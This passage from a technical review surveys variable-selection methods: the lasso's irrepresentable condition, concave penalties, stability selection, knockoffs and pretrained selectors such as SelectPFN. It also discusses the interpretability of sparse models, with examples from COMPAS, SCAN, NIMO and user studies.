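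At λ = 1, the three coefficients are 3.57, 3.57 and 0.71. For any λ below 3.5 the lasso keeps all three inputs, and between 3.5 and 6 it keeps only x₃, the irrelevant one. Sampling error can hide the problem when λ is about as small as the noise in the coefficients. But only about half of all data sets, however large, have any λ that selects exactly the relevant inputs.

Zhao and Yu (2006) generalized this calculation in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* as the irrepresentable condition. To check it, one regresses each irrelevant input on the relevant inputs, reverses the sign of every coefficient whose input has a negative effect on the outcome, and adds up all the coefficients. The sum for each irrelevant input must lie strictly between −1 and 1. Here it is 1.2. If the effects were 5 and −5, it would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the lasso could select the right two inputs.

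Zhao and Yu proved that, for a fixed set of inputs, if the condition holds with some margin, then with a suitable λ the probability of selecting exactly the right inputs tends to one as the sample grows. If a sum lies outside the range, no choice of λ achieves this.

To see how demanding the condition is, they generated random correlation matrices and counted how many met it when all effects were positive:

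| Number of inputs | One in eight relevant | One in four relevant | Half relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 72.7% | 33.8% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |

The condition always holds if every correlation is small enough, but with ten relevant inputs that means below about 0.05. It also holds whenever the inputs can be ordered so that the correlation between two of them shrinks by a constant factor with each step between them. Luo and Halabi tested their network on inputs correlated this way, and several of the simulations below also use such inputs, so these tests leave out the pattern of correlation under which the lasso fails.

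*The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008) points out that an analyst cannot check the condition on real data without knowing which inputs are relevant. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) proves that the lasso's coefficients can converge to the true values even when the condition fails. In the example, the coefficient of x₃ is 0.71λ, which approaches zero as λ does. For this reason, *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) recommends the lasso as a filter that keeps the relevant inputs along with some irrelevant ones for a second step to remove.

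### What concave penalties need instead

Zhao and Yu attributed the failure to shrinkage. The lasso shrinks the coefficients of x₁ and x₂, which it compensates for by including x₃. Zhao and Yu suggested a penalty that shrinks large coefficients less, but such a penalty is not convex.

MCP with λ = 1 and γ = 3 selects the right inputs in the example. Its slope is zero at a coefficient of 5, so it doesn't shrink the coefficients of x₁ and x₂, and neither input leaves anything in the residual for x₃ to fit. One step of the local linear approximation, starting from the lasso's solution, gives coefficients of exactly 5, 5 and 0.

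This solution depends on large true coefficients. If they were 1.2 instead of 5, MCP without x₃ would shrink them to 0.3, where the penalty's slope is still 0.9. The covariance of x₃ with the residual would then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.08, which exceeds λ, so x₃ would enter the model. In general, the sum in the irrepresentable condition is multiplied by the ratio of the penalty's slope at the relevant coefficients to its slope at zero. This ratio is always 1 for the lasso. A concave penalty makes it small only for coefficients well above λ, and λ must exceed the noise.

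A concave penalty replaces a condition on the correlations with a condition on the size of the effects. The analyst cannot verify this new condition either, and the algorithm must also reach the right local minimum.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed judging each input by how often a method selects it. They draw a random half of the data, run the lasso over a range of λ, note which inputs it selects at each value, and repeat this many times. They keep an input if, for at least one λ, the share of random halves in which the lasso selects it reaches a cutoff π, such as 90 per cent.

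The procedure comes with a limit on errors. If the lasso selects q of the d inputs on average from each half, counting every input it selects anywhere in the range of λ, then

expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × d)

With 1,000 inputs, q = 20 and π = 0.9, the average number of false selections is at most 400/800, or 0.5. The analyst chooses a tolerable number of errors and sets the range of λ to match, so cross-validation is unnecessary.

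The limit is less useful when many inputs are relevant. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making q large enough to include all of them. With 50 relevant inputs out of 200, q is then at least 50, so the limit is at least about 16 false selections, even at π = 0.9.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with the activity of 4,088 genes as inputs. They left six genes intact and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples to make them irrelevant. The lasso with cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. When the penalty on each gene also varied at random, all six unshuffled genes stood out before any shuffled one.

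But shuffling also removes any real correlation between the six genes and the rest, so this test contains no input like x₃. The error limit doesn't account for such inputs either, because it assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and that all irrelevant inputs are interchangeable, with none more likely to be selected than another. With strong effects, the lasso selects x₃ from practically every half of the data at any λ well above the noise. Stability selection then keeps x₃ every time, even if the formula gives a limit of 0.5 false selections on average. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the version with random penalties can select the right inputs given enough data, even where the plain lasso's condition fails.

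*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes both assumptions. Their method splits the data into two halves, runs the selection on each, and repeats this with new splits. Their limit applies to the number of kept inputs that the underlying method rarely selects, whether these are relevant or not. That makes the result more general, but the limit does not cover x₃, because the lasso selects it often.

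### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015, and Candès and colleagues extended them in 2018 to outcomes that depend on the inputs in any way. The method adds a synthetic copy of each input to the data and checks whether the original predicts the outcome better than its copy.

It controls the false discovery rate. The false discovery proportion is the share of false selections among the selected inputs, counted as zero if there are none, and the rate is its average over repeated data sets. The procedure has four steps:

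1. Generate a copy of each input without using the outcome. Exchanging any set of inputs with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all 2d columns unchanged.
2. Fit a function to the originals and copies together, and measure the importance of each column, for example by the size of its lasso coefficient.
3. Give each input a score, the importance of the original minus that of its copy.
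4. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) is no greater than the target rate. Select the inputs with scores of at least t.

An irrelevant input and its copy are interchangeable, so the input's score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. If 20 scores lie above t and one lies below −t, the ratio is (1 + 1)/20, which meets a target of 10 per cent.

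Knockoffs handle x₃ correctly because its copy also has a correlation of 0.6 with x₁ and x₂. The lasso may still use x₃ to make up for shrinkage, but it is just as likely to use the copy. Knockoffs therefore control the false selection rate even though the irrepresentable condition fails.

This protection makes relevant inputs harder to find, because strong correlations among the inputs force the copies to resemble the originals. In the example with three inputs, the simplest construction gives every copy a correlation of 0.70 with its original. The copy of x₁ therefore also predicts the outcome fairly well, which lowers the score of x₁.

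The procedure also has difficulty when few inputs are relevant. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 10 per cent requires at least ten selections, even if no score is negative. If only five inputs are relevant, the procedure will usually select nothing.

The analyst must also know the joint distribution of the inputs, which is realistic in some designed experiments but rarely elsewhere. If the analyst estimates the distribution instead, the guarantee is only approximate.

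Even an exact guarantee on the false discovery rate limits only the average share of false selections, so a single list can be worse. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond False Discovery Rate* that if the rate is at most 10 per cent, the chance that more than half of a list is false can still be as high as 20 per cent. They work with SLOPE, a variant of the lasso that controls the false discovery rate through its penalty, which is strongest for the largest coefficient and progressively weaker for the others. With 1,000 uncorrelated inputs, noise of standard deviation 1 and a target rate of 10 per cent, the penalty strength is 3.89 for the largest coefficient, 3.29 for the tenth and 2.58 for the hundredth. They propose new sequences of strengths that limit the probability that a list contains too many false selections, or too high a share of them, and that also work for groups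 of coefficients. The proofs cover only orthogonal designs, where the inputs are uncorrelated and the problems caused by correlation don't arise.

### GRIP2

The knockoff method works with any importance measure that treats original inputs and their knockoff copies alike, so the measure can come from a penalised neural network. In *GRIP2*, Zou and Tian (2026) built such a measure for very noisy data with strongly correlated inputs. In such data, one value of λ may favour an input while another favours a different input correlated with it.

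Zou and Tian's network takes all 2d columns as inputs. The penalty is λ times the sum of ‖Wⱼ‖^r over the columns, where Wⱼ is the vector of first-layer weights of column j. At r = 1 this is the group lasso, and below 1 it is concave. A ridge penalty on the later layers keeps the network from evading the first penalty by shrinking the first-layer weights and enlarging later ones to compensate. The importance of a column is the average length of Wⱼ over many combinations of λ and r, with r between 0.1 and 1. Zou and Tian expect relevant inputs to keep long weight vectors under most combinations, and irrelevant inputs to keep them under only a few.

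Training a separate network for each combination of λ and r would take too long. Instead, the algorithm draws a new λ and r at random after every 25 or 50 training steps, records all the lengths just before each change, and averages them at the end. A run of 5,000 steps covers 200 or 100 combinations, respectively. The weights have little time to settle between changes, and ordinary gradient steps rarely make them exactly zero. Neither problem affects the error guarantee, because the penalty is used only to rank the inputs, and the knockoff threshold selects them.

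The main simulation had 20,000 data points and 500 inputs. Every fifth input was relevant, and neighbouring inputs had correlations of up to 0.8. The outcome was the sine of a weighted sum plus noise, and a perfect model would explain only 17 per cent of its variation. That figure is closer to real observational data than in most simulations in this field. At the highest correlation and a target rate of 10 per cent, GRIP2 found the largest share of the relevant inputs (the highest power).

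A second experiment used real measurements from smartphone sensors with simulated outcomes, so the copies were only approximate. GRIP2 stayed within the target rate, but DeepPINK, an earlier knockoff network, often exceeded it, as did a linear method that ranks inputs by when they enter the lasso.

Zou and Tian also looked for mutations that make HIV resistant to each of seven drugs, and compared the mutations each method selected with a list of known resistance mutations. They ran each method 50 times per drug with a target rate of 5 per cent.

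| Method | Power | False discovery rate | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP2 | 22.2% | 4.3% | 53% |
| Order of entry into the lasso | 19.1% | 3.7% | 51% |
| Network with SHAP importance scores | 7.0% | 2.9% | 73% |
| DeepPINK | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The overlap between two runs is the number of mutations that both selected, divided by the number that at least one selected. DeepPINK's overlap is perfect only because its runs selected no mutations.

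GRIP2's advantage over the linear method is small, and the standard errors on both power figures are nearly 3 percentage points. GRIP2 did better for four drugs, about equally well for one and worse for two. It missed more than three quarters of the known mutations, and two runs on the same data shared only about half of their selections, partly because each run generates new copies. The copies in this experiment matched only the correlations in the data. Barber and Candès's proof for such copies covers linear models, so it does not guarantee the 4.3 per cent rate observed for the network.

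### Testing the inputs that remain

Many analysts fit an ordinary regression to the selected inputs and report its p-values. These are misleading if the same outcomes were used to select the inputs. In the earlier example, the lasso with 990 null inputs and a threshold of 3.3 times the noise makes about one false selection. A null input is selected only if its least-squares coefficient exceeds that threshold, so an ordinary test gives every false selection a p-value below 0.001.

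Splitting the data avoids this. The analyst selects inputs on one part and tests them on the other, but each step then has fewer data points. Lei, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models*, split the outcomes instead of the people, a technique called data fission. They draw artificial noise W with the same covariance as the real noise and make two versions of the outcomes Y:

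Y + kW for selecting inputs

Y − W/k for testing them

The two versions are independent if the noise is normally distributed. With k = 1, an outcome of 10 and artificial noise of 2 give the versions 12 and 8. Each version then has twice the original noise variance, so it carries about as much information as half the data, but both steps still include everyone. A smaller k leaves more information for selection and less for testing.

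Because the second version is independent of the first, any method can be used to select the inputs. Lei and colleagues name LassoNet as an example and illustrate the approach with a sparse neural network and a model tree. Their data are repeated measurements of the same people, and the inputs predict each person's starting level and rate of change. In simulations, fission gave valid intervals and was more precise than splitting the participants. When the noise covariance has to be estimated, as it usually does, the theory holds only for large samples.

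A valid test still does not show that the selection was right. Lei and colleagues define the coefficients as those of the best linear approximation that uses the selected inputs. If the lasso with λ between 3.5 and 6 has kept only x₃, the coefficient of x₃ is 6, and a valid confidence interval will correctly contain 6 and exclude 0. If the lasso has kept all three inputs, the coefficient of x₃ is 0, and a valid 95 per cent interval will contain 0 in 95 per cent of data sets. The test can therefore show that x₃ was wrongly selected only if x₁ and x₂ were selected too.

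### A network trained to select

*SelectPFN* (Luo, October 2026) replaced the penalty with a pretrained network. Luo, who had developed the concave first-layer penalties with Halabi, trained a transformer on simulated data sets whose relevant inputs were known. Given a new data set, the network returns the probability that each input is relevant and selects the inputs with probabilities above one half. There is no λ to choose and no fitting to the new data. The smaller of two versions took about five hours to train on one graphics card and selects from 500 inputs in 0.04 seconds.

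The simulated data sets contain many kinds of functions, including linear and additive functions, trees and interactions. The largest family consists of random neural networks in which all first-layer weights of an irrelevant input are zero, which is the pattern a group penalty is designed to produce.

To predict from a single list of selected inputs, Luo removes the other columns and runs the network again, so the prediction for a new point ignores them exactly. The recommended prediction averages over 64 lists drawn at random from the probabilities, so it can depend on inputs that are missing from the reported list.

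The main test used 7,200 data sets, each with 100 or 300 data points and 50 to 500 inputs. Luo used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, to measure how well each method ranked the inputs. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of inputs so far that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant inputs found so far.

| Method | Area | Relevant inputs found | False discovery proportion |
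|---|---|---|---|
| SelectPFN, larger version | 0.771 | 63% | 7% |
| SelectPFN, smaller version | 0.754 | 61% | 7% |
| LassoNet | 0.543 | 57% | 63% |
| SCAD | 0.513 | 50% | 57% |
| Lasso | 0.512 | 52% | 65% |
| MCP | 0.509 | 45% | 38% |
| Network with group MCP | 0.486 | 67% | 87% |

The larger version gained 0.23 over LassoNet, 0.26 over the lasso and 0.28 over the network with group MCP. It found exactly the right inputs in 21.5 per cent of the data sets, which the penalised methods almost never did. Among the linear methods, MCP made far fewer false selections than the lasso, as the theory of shrinkage predicts, but it also found fewer relevant inputs.

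Some of the gap in false selections comes from how λ was chosen for the competing methods. Luo's comparison used their default rules or cross-validation, which chooses λ for prediction and tends to select many inputs. The comparison also leaves out the adaptive lasso and refitting, which reduce this problem. The network with group MCP was a fast, simplified version without the tuning that Luo and Halabi had used, so its 87 per cent does not contradict their earlier result of about four inputs out of a thousand. The ranking comparison depends less on λ and supports SelectPFN more firmly.

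Luo then simulated outcomes from the inputs of four real data sets, where correlations are stronger and less regular. The gains were similar, at 0.17 to 0.26, but SelectPFN's false discovery proportion rose from 7 per cent to 21–23 per cent. In a test with real outcomes, Luo added shuffled columns as inputs known to be irrelevant. The larger version of SelectPFN selected two inputs on average, and 11 per cent of its selections were shuffled columns. The lasso selected about 19, of which 39 per cent were shuffled. Selecting fewer inputs reduced accuracy somewhat. SelectPFN's error was 30 per cent above that of TabPFN, a pretrained network that uses every column, while the lasso's was 22 to 25 per cent above it.

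Correlated inputs also make the list harder to interpret. The network divides its probability among inputs that carry the same information, so two near copies of a relevant input may each get slightly less than one half, and the list then omits both. When several correlated inputs have moderate probabilities, Luo advises treating this as evidence that at least one of those inputs matters.

### Interactions and the choice of training data

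SelectPFN can miss an input because its training data contained too few functions like the true one. One test function includes sin(x₃x₄), and neither x₃ nor x₄ affects the outcome by itself. With 800 data points, a version trained without such functions selected x₃ and x₄ in only 6 per cent of cases. The standard version, which had such functions as 12 per cent of its training functions, selected the two inputs in 36 per cent of cases, and the larger network selected them in 52 per cent.

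Luo then trained networks that differed only in this share. With 800 data points and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the networks selected the two inputs in 1 per cent of cases when the share was zero, 12 per cent when it was 0.03 and 82 per cent when it was 0.30, with no increase in false selections.

A theorem explains the pattern for an exact Bayesian calculation. The amount of data needed to detect an input depends on ω, the prior weight of the functions that use the input in the way the true function does. When ω is small, nv/σ² must reach about 2 × log(1/ω), where n is the sample size, v is the part of the outcome's variance that only this input can explain, and σ² is the noise variance. Each tenfold reduction in ω raises this requirement by about 4.6. If ω is zero, no amount of data is enough. For the trained networks, the requirement rose even faster as ω fell, because they also learn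 rare kinds of function less well.

An additive model misses x₁x₂ because its formula cannot represent a product. SelectPFN's formula is more general, but its training data limit it in a similar way, and a user cannot see this limit from the network's output.

### Good on average, wrong for one function

Training minimises the average error over all simulated data sets, but an analyst has data from one unknown function. Luo proved that a small average error does not guarantee that a network selects the right inputs for that function. To prove this, Luo constructed networks that agree with the exact Bayesian calculation almost everywhere but select the wrong inputs on nearly all data sets from one chosen function. As the sample grows, the share of such data sets in the training distribution shrinks towards zero, so the mistake barely changes the average error.

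This proof shows that such a failure is possible, but does not show that SelectPFN itself fails in this way. Such failures become impossible if the average error is low enough, but the required level is so low that ordinary training results cannot confirm that a network has reached it. On small problems where Luo could compute the exact probabilities, the larger network's list matched the exact one in 85 per cent of cases. The differences were concentrated among close calls, with the 5 per cent of inputs whose exact probability was within 0.1 of one half accounting for 44 per cent of them.

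Luo gives a specially trained network the original inputs and their knockoff copies in random order, and uses the difference between their probabilities as the score. The false discovery rate then stays within the target for any network, however it was trained, provided that the copies are exact. With 20 relevant inputs and a target of 10 per cent, the network found 47 per cent of them and the lasso 33 per cent. With five to eight relevant inputs, the network found only 4 per cent, because that target requires at least ten selections. Raising the target to 20 per cent increased this to 49 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the lasso.

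### MambaPFN

*Amortized Nonlinear Variable Selection with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Zhu and Zhu, November 2026) presents a second pretrained selector, MambaPFN. It aims to find the Markov blanket, the smallest set of inputs that makes all the others uninformative about the outcome.

The two selectors differ mainly in their training data. Luo always computes the outcome from the inputs, while Zhu and Zhu draw random networks of cause and effect in which the outcome can also influence some inputs. The Markov blanket then includes the causes of the outcome, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. If a disease and a medicine both affect blood pressure, the medicine alone may reveal nothing about the disease, but it helps interpret a blood pressure reading. MambaPFN should select both the reading and the medicine, although neither causes the disease.

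Zhu and Zhu tested MambaPFN with 15 to 35 inputs, far fewer than the 500 in Luo's tests. It usually selected inputs more accurately than the lasso, SCAD, stochastic gates and a knockoff method. The test data came from the same generator as the training data, which favours MambaPFN, while Luo's test functions came from outside the training distribution. Zhu and Zhu did not compare MambaPFN with SelectPFN, and they offer no control of false selections. Accuracy kept improving as they increased the training data from 9,600 to 320,000 data sets and the network from 59,000 to 11 million coefficients.

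They also predicted how many comments a Facebook post would receive, using 53 inputs and about 41,000 posts. They used separate parts of the data to select inputs, fit a network to them and test it. MambaPFN selected three inputs: the age of the post, the number of comments in the last 24 hours, and the change in that number from one day to the next. A network with these three explained nearly 20 per cent more of the variation than one with the inputs chosen by the best rival method, and it also beat a network with all 53. The third input has a roughly V-shaped relation to the outcome, because both a sharp rise and a sharp fall in comments indicate an active post. A linear method cannot represent that shape with one input and may need several others to approximate it.

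## What a list of used inputs explains about a model

A short list of the inputs a model uses, such as the three measurements the lasso kept for the prostate patients, guarantees that no other input affects the predictions. It doesn't show how the listed inputs affect them, including whether each one raises or lowers the predictions. Several methods add that information while still removing inputs. Experiments on whether simpler or more transparent models help people have given mixed results.

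### What exclusion guarantees

If a fitted function ignores xⱼ, nobody has to measure xⱼ for a new case, and mistakes in recording it don't affect the prediction. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 factors. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that if typing errors affect 1 per cent of the entries, more than half of the forms contain at least one. If errors are independent, 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries would contain an error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

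An excluded input is guaranteed not to affect the prediction only if its coefficient is exactly zero. With a coefficient of 0.001, entering 5,000 instead of 5 changes the prediction by about 5. The guarantee also covers only the finished function. The excluded inputs took part in the selection, so different values for them in the training data might have led to a different list.

### Scores computed after fitting

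The usual alternative is to fit a model that uses every input and then compute importance scores. Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the prediction error rises. Shapley values give each input a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. An input's share is its average contribution when the inputs are revealed one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Luo objects that such scores do not restrict the prediction to the inputs they rank highly.

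A permutation score can be zero for an input that the model uses. Suppose the outcome is x₁ plus noise with variance 1, and an overfitted model predicts x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₂ has variance 1 and is independent of x₁ and the noise. On new data, the average squared error is 1.25. Shuffling x₂ replaces each value with another that is equally unrelated to the outcome, so the error stays at 1.25. Every prediction depends on x₂, but its score is zero because the score measures how much an input helps accuracy, and x₂ doesn't help.

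Shapley values would reveal x₂ in that example, but they too can be tiny when an input affects the prediction for only a few people. Suppose the model is x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ is standard normal and x₂, independent of x₁, is 1 for one person in a thousand and 0 for everyone else. The average absolute Shapley value is about 0.8 for x₁ and 0.006 for x₂. If the model is correct, the permutation scores are 2 and 0.018. An analyst would probably dismiss x₂, although it raises the prediction by 3 for people with x₂ = 1, which is more than x₁ shifts it for almost anyone.

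### What the list leaves open

The functions x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and x₁x₂ all have the same list of used inputs. Increasing x₂ increases the first function, decreases the second, and increases or decreases the third depending on the sign of x₁.

A correct list of used inputs also does not identify causes. Rudin reports that Zech and colleagues found their neural network for X-rays was picking up the word "portable" in the images, which marks the type of machine. If the machine type were a separate input, a selection method could rightly keep it because it helps predict the diagnosis. But the machine does not cause the disease, and the predictions could become much worse when a hospital buys new equipment.

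### Near-duplicates and proxies

Suppose x₁ and x₂ both measure a quantity with variance 1, each with its own measurement error of variance 0.01. The outcome is that quantity plus noise with variance 1. The best model using only x₁ has an average squared error of 1.0099, as does the best model using only x₂. Using both lowers the error only to 1.0050. No realistic amount of data would separate the three models by their accuracy, so a reader who sees x₁ but not x₂ on the list cannot conclude that x₂ is unimportant. Rudin calls the set of all models with nearly the best accuracy the Rashomon set, and expects it to be large for many data sets.

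A model can also exclude an input but still use information about it from other inputs. Suppose a model predicts a person's risk of arrest as 10 per cent plus 10 per cent for each previous arrest. Members of one group have three previous arrests on average, and members of another have one. Group membership is not an input, so changing a person's recorded group would not change their prediction, but the average predicted risk is 40 per cent in the first group and 20 per cent in the second.

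The dispute over COMPAS depended on this distinction. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect after controlling for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. If the true score rises more steeply with age or criminal history than a straight line allows, a linear model can compensate by using any correlated input, including race. A published formula would settle whether COMPAS uses race directly, but not whether using proxies for race is fair.

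### Interpretable by construction

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that people can read directly, rather than on black boxes explained afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user may not know which cases those are.

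Rudin's main example is a list of three rules for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it is about as accurate as COMPAS. The algorithm CORELS found the rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. At λ = 0.01, each rule must lower the error by at least one percentage point. Counting penalties like this one are hard to minimise exactly, but CORELS found the best list for these data in under a minute.

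Such models may exist in many fields because a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. The near-duplicates that make a list ambiguous therefore also make a short list easier to find. Rudin limits the claim about accuracy mainly to tables of meaningful inputs. In a project on New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set, while understanding the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements. Pretrained networks for tables have since made the claim harder to defend. In Luo's tests on real outcomes, the network that used every column predicted clearly better than the methods that selected a few.

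Others dispute that simple models are easier to understand. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) says that a model's complexity is often a misleading proxy for its interpretability. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Andrew Bell and colleagues of real policy problems. Their results only partly support Rudin. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but they also found that the supposedly interpretable models were not inherently more explainable.

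*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) makes a different objection, that people care about the decisions made about themselves, so each explanation should be short even if the whole model is not. The paper's measure, SEV, is based on how many inputs have to change before the prediction switches. In Rudin's rule list, the prediction for a 40-year-old with five prior offences can be switched by lowering only the number of offences. That explanation is enough for the person concerned, but an auditor checking whether a model ever uses race, or a hospital deciding which tests to stop ordering, still needs the list of inputs the whole model uses.

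### SCAN

Graphs show what a list leaves out, namely how each input acts. Neural additive models use small networks to draw one curve for each input, but adding a surface for every pair soon becomes too expensive. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, designed a network that learns which inputs to combine. Its prediction is a weighted sum of many terms of the form

h(α₁B₁(x₁) + α₂B₂(x₂) + … + α_dB_d(x_d))

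where h is an S-shaped curve and each B is a smooth step from one level to another. The weights α are positive and add up to 1. Each term has its own weights and steps, so different terms can use different inputs.

The weights come from adjustable scores θ. Each weight αⱼ is exp(θⱼ/T) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all inputs, where T is the temperature. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.2 gives 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. Training starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually.

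No weight ever reaches zero, so at first every term uses every input. After training, Park and colleagues remove all weights of 0.01 or less, which in the example leaves only the first input. They acknowledge that this can change the predictions. The cut-off doesn't depend on the height of the step, even though a weight of 0.01 on a step of height 100 has as much effect as a weight of 1 on a step of height 1.

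Adding up the terms that use the same inputs gives a curve or surface for each combination, but these are not yet unique. Park and colleagues give the example

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

The curve for x₁ rises on the left and falls on the right, although the two functions are identical. To make the curves unique, SCAN requires each curve or surface to average zero over each of its inputs. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, both versions then become

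1.25 + 1.5(x₁ − ½) + 1.5(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

In simulations, SCAN distinguished real curves and pairs from spurious ones better than five earlier additive methods did. It also detected combinations of three inputs, which the other methods could not represent. On nine benchmark data sets, it mostly predicted better than those methods. Although SCAN includes interactions, its typical error on the four regression tasks was still 4 to 9 per cent higher than that of XGBoost, a standard method that adds up many decision trees. On the five classification tasks, SCAN and XGBoost ranked cases about equally well.

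Park and colleagues also used the activity of 12,502 genes to predict whether chemotherapy would eliminate a patient's invasive breast cancer. They trained SCAN on 306 patients and tested it on another 182. The resulting model uses 53 genes, through 53 curves, seven surfaces for pairs of genes and one function of three genes. It ranked a patient who responded above one who did not 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for the best competing model. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. A doctor could look up how the prediction changes with any of the 53 genes. But only 57 of the training patients had responded, so many other sets of genes might have predicted the response equally well.

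### NIMO

Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, kept the coefficients of a linear model and let a neural network adjust them for each person:

f(x) = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ(1 + gⱼ(other inputs))

Every input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each correction gⱼ is zero when all the other inputs are at their means. For someone who is average in everything except xⱼ, the prediction is therefore exactly β₀ + βⱼxⱼ, as in linear regression. One network computes all the corrections.

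The coefficient may be accurate for very few people. In one of the simulations, x₁ affects the outcome mainly through the term 3x₁(1 + tanh(10x₂)), so its coefficient is 3. But the factor multiplying x₁ is 3 only when x₂ is almost exactly average, and is close to 0 for lower values of x₂ and close to 6 for higher ones. The simulation spreads x₂ evenly between −2 and 2, so the factor lies between 0.3 and 5.7 for only about 7 per cent of people.

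An input xⱼ with a coefficient of zero can still affect the prediction through the corrections to other coefficients. The function x₁x₂ has a slope of zero at the mean, so NIMO can approximate it only with tiny coefficients and huge corrections. Both coefficients look negligible, although the two inputs completely determine the outcome. The model ignores an input only if its coefficient and its first-layer weights in the network are all zero.

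Xu and colleagues use a lasso penalty on the coefficients, with an optional power penalty to reduce shrinkage, and a group lasso on the first layer. Later layers could undo the first layer's shrinkage by rescaling its output, so the method adds noise to that output during training. Enlarging the signal then enlarges the noise too. In one simulation, the network trained without the group penalty used two irrelevant inputs and predicted worse.

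The table gives the average squared error in four simulations. The noise variance was 0.01 in the first three and 1 in the last, where the outcome was x₁² + x₂² + x₃² plus noise.

| Method | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 50 inputs | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 3.16 | 3.34 | 13.12 | 5.31 |
| Ordinary network | 1.11 | 1.48 | 13.72 | – |
| Neural additive model | 3.43 | 5.13 | 16.54 | – |
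| LassoNet | 0.08 | 2.61 | 1.74 | 1.03 |
| NIMO | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 5.34 |

Xu and colleagues generated the first three data sets from NIMO's own formula, which explains much of its lead. NIMO fails on the squares because no correction gⱼ may depend on xⱼ itself. This restriction makes the coefficients readable. When Xu and colleagues added squares and products as extra inputs, NIMO's error fell to 1.01.

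On real data, ranking the inputs by their slopes at the mean gave very different orders for different methods. Among 13 inputs for predicting house values in Boston, access to highways ranked first in NIMO, fourth in the lasso, twelfth in LassoNet and last in the neural additive model. Among ten inputs for predicting the progression of diabetes, one blood measurement ranked third in the lasso and last in NIMO, although the two methods predicted about equally well. Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between NIMO and the lasso to groups of strongly correlated inputs, as in the example with two measurements of the same quantity.

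### Whether simpler models help people

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the first three experiments, some participants used a model with two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others used a model with eight. Some saw the coefficients and others only the prediction. The two models were almost equally accurate, and their rounded predictions were identical for nearly all the apartments, so the groups differed mainly in what they saw of the model.

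In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-input model guessed best, while those who saw all eight coefficients guessed worst, worse even than those who saw none.

People followed the short, visible model no more closely than the long, hidden one, though on average they would have done better to copy either. Seeing the coefficients also made people less likely to correct a serious mistake. The two-input model priced an apartment at $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it predicted $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more than for the same apartment with one bathroom. The number of inputs made no clear difference to how much people corrected this prediction.

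Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible coefficients distracted people from the odd apartment. When participants in the third experiment made their own estimates before seeing any model, visible coefficients no longer did harm. In the fourth, with a warning about the unusual combination of rooms, participants who saw the coefficients no longer differed significantly from those who didn't. But the researchers used the coefficients to work out which apartments the model would misprice.

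Later evidence on sparse explanations is mixed. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared explanations with different properties. When people had to predict how a model would respond to changed inputs, sparse explanations worked as well as expected only for the best-performing participants. In another task, under time pressure, people did better with sparse explanations than with ones designed to be faithful to the model.

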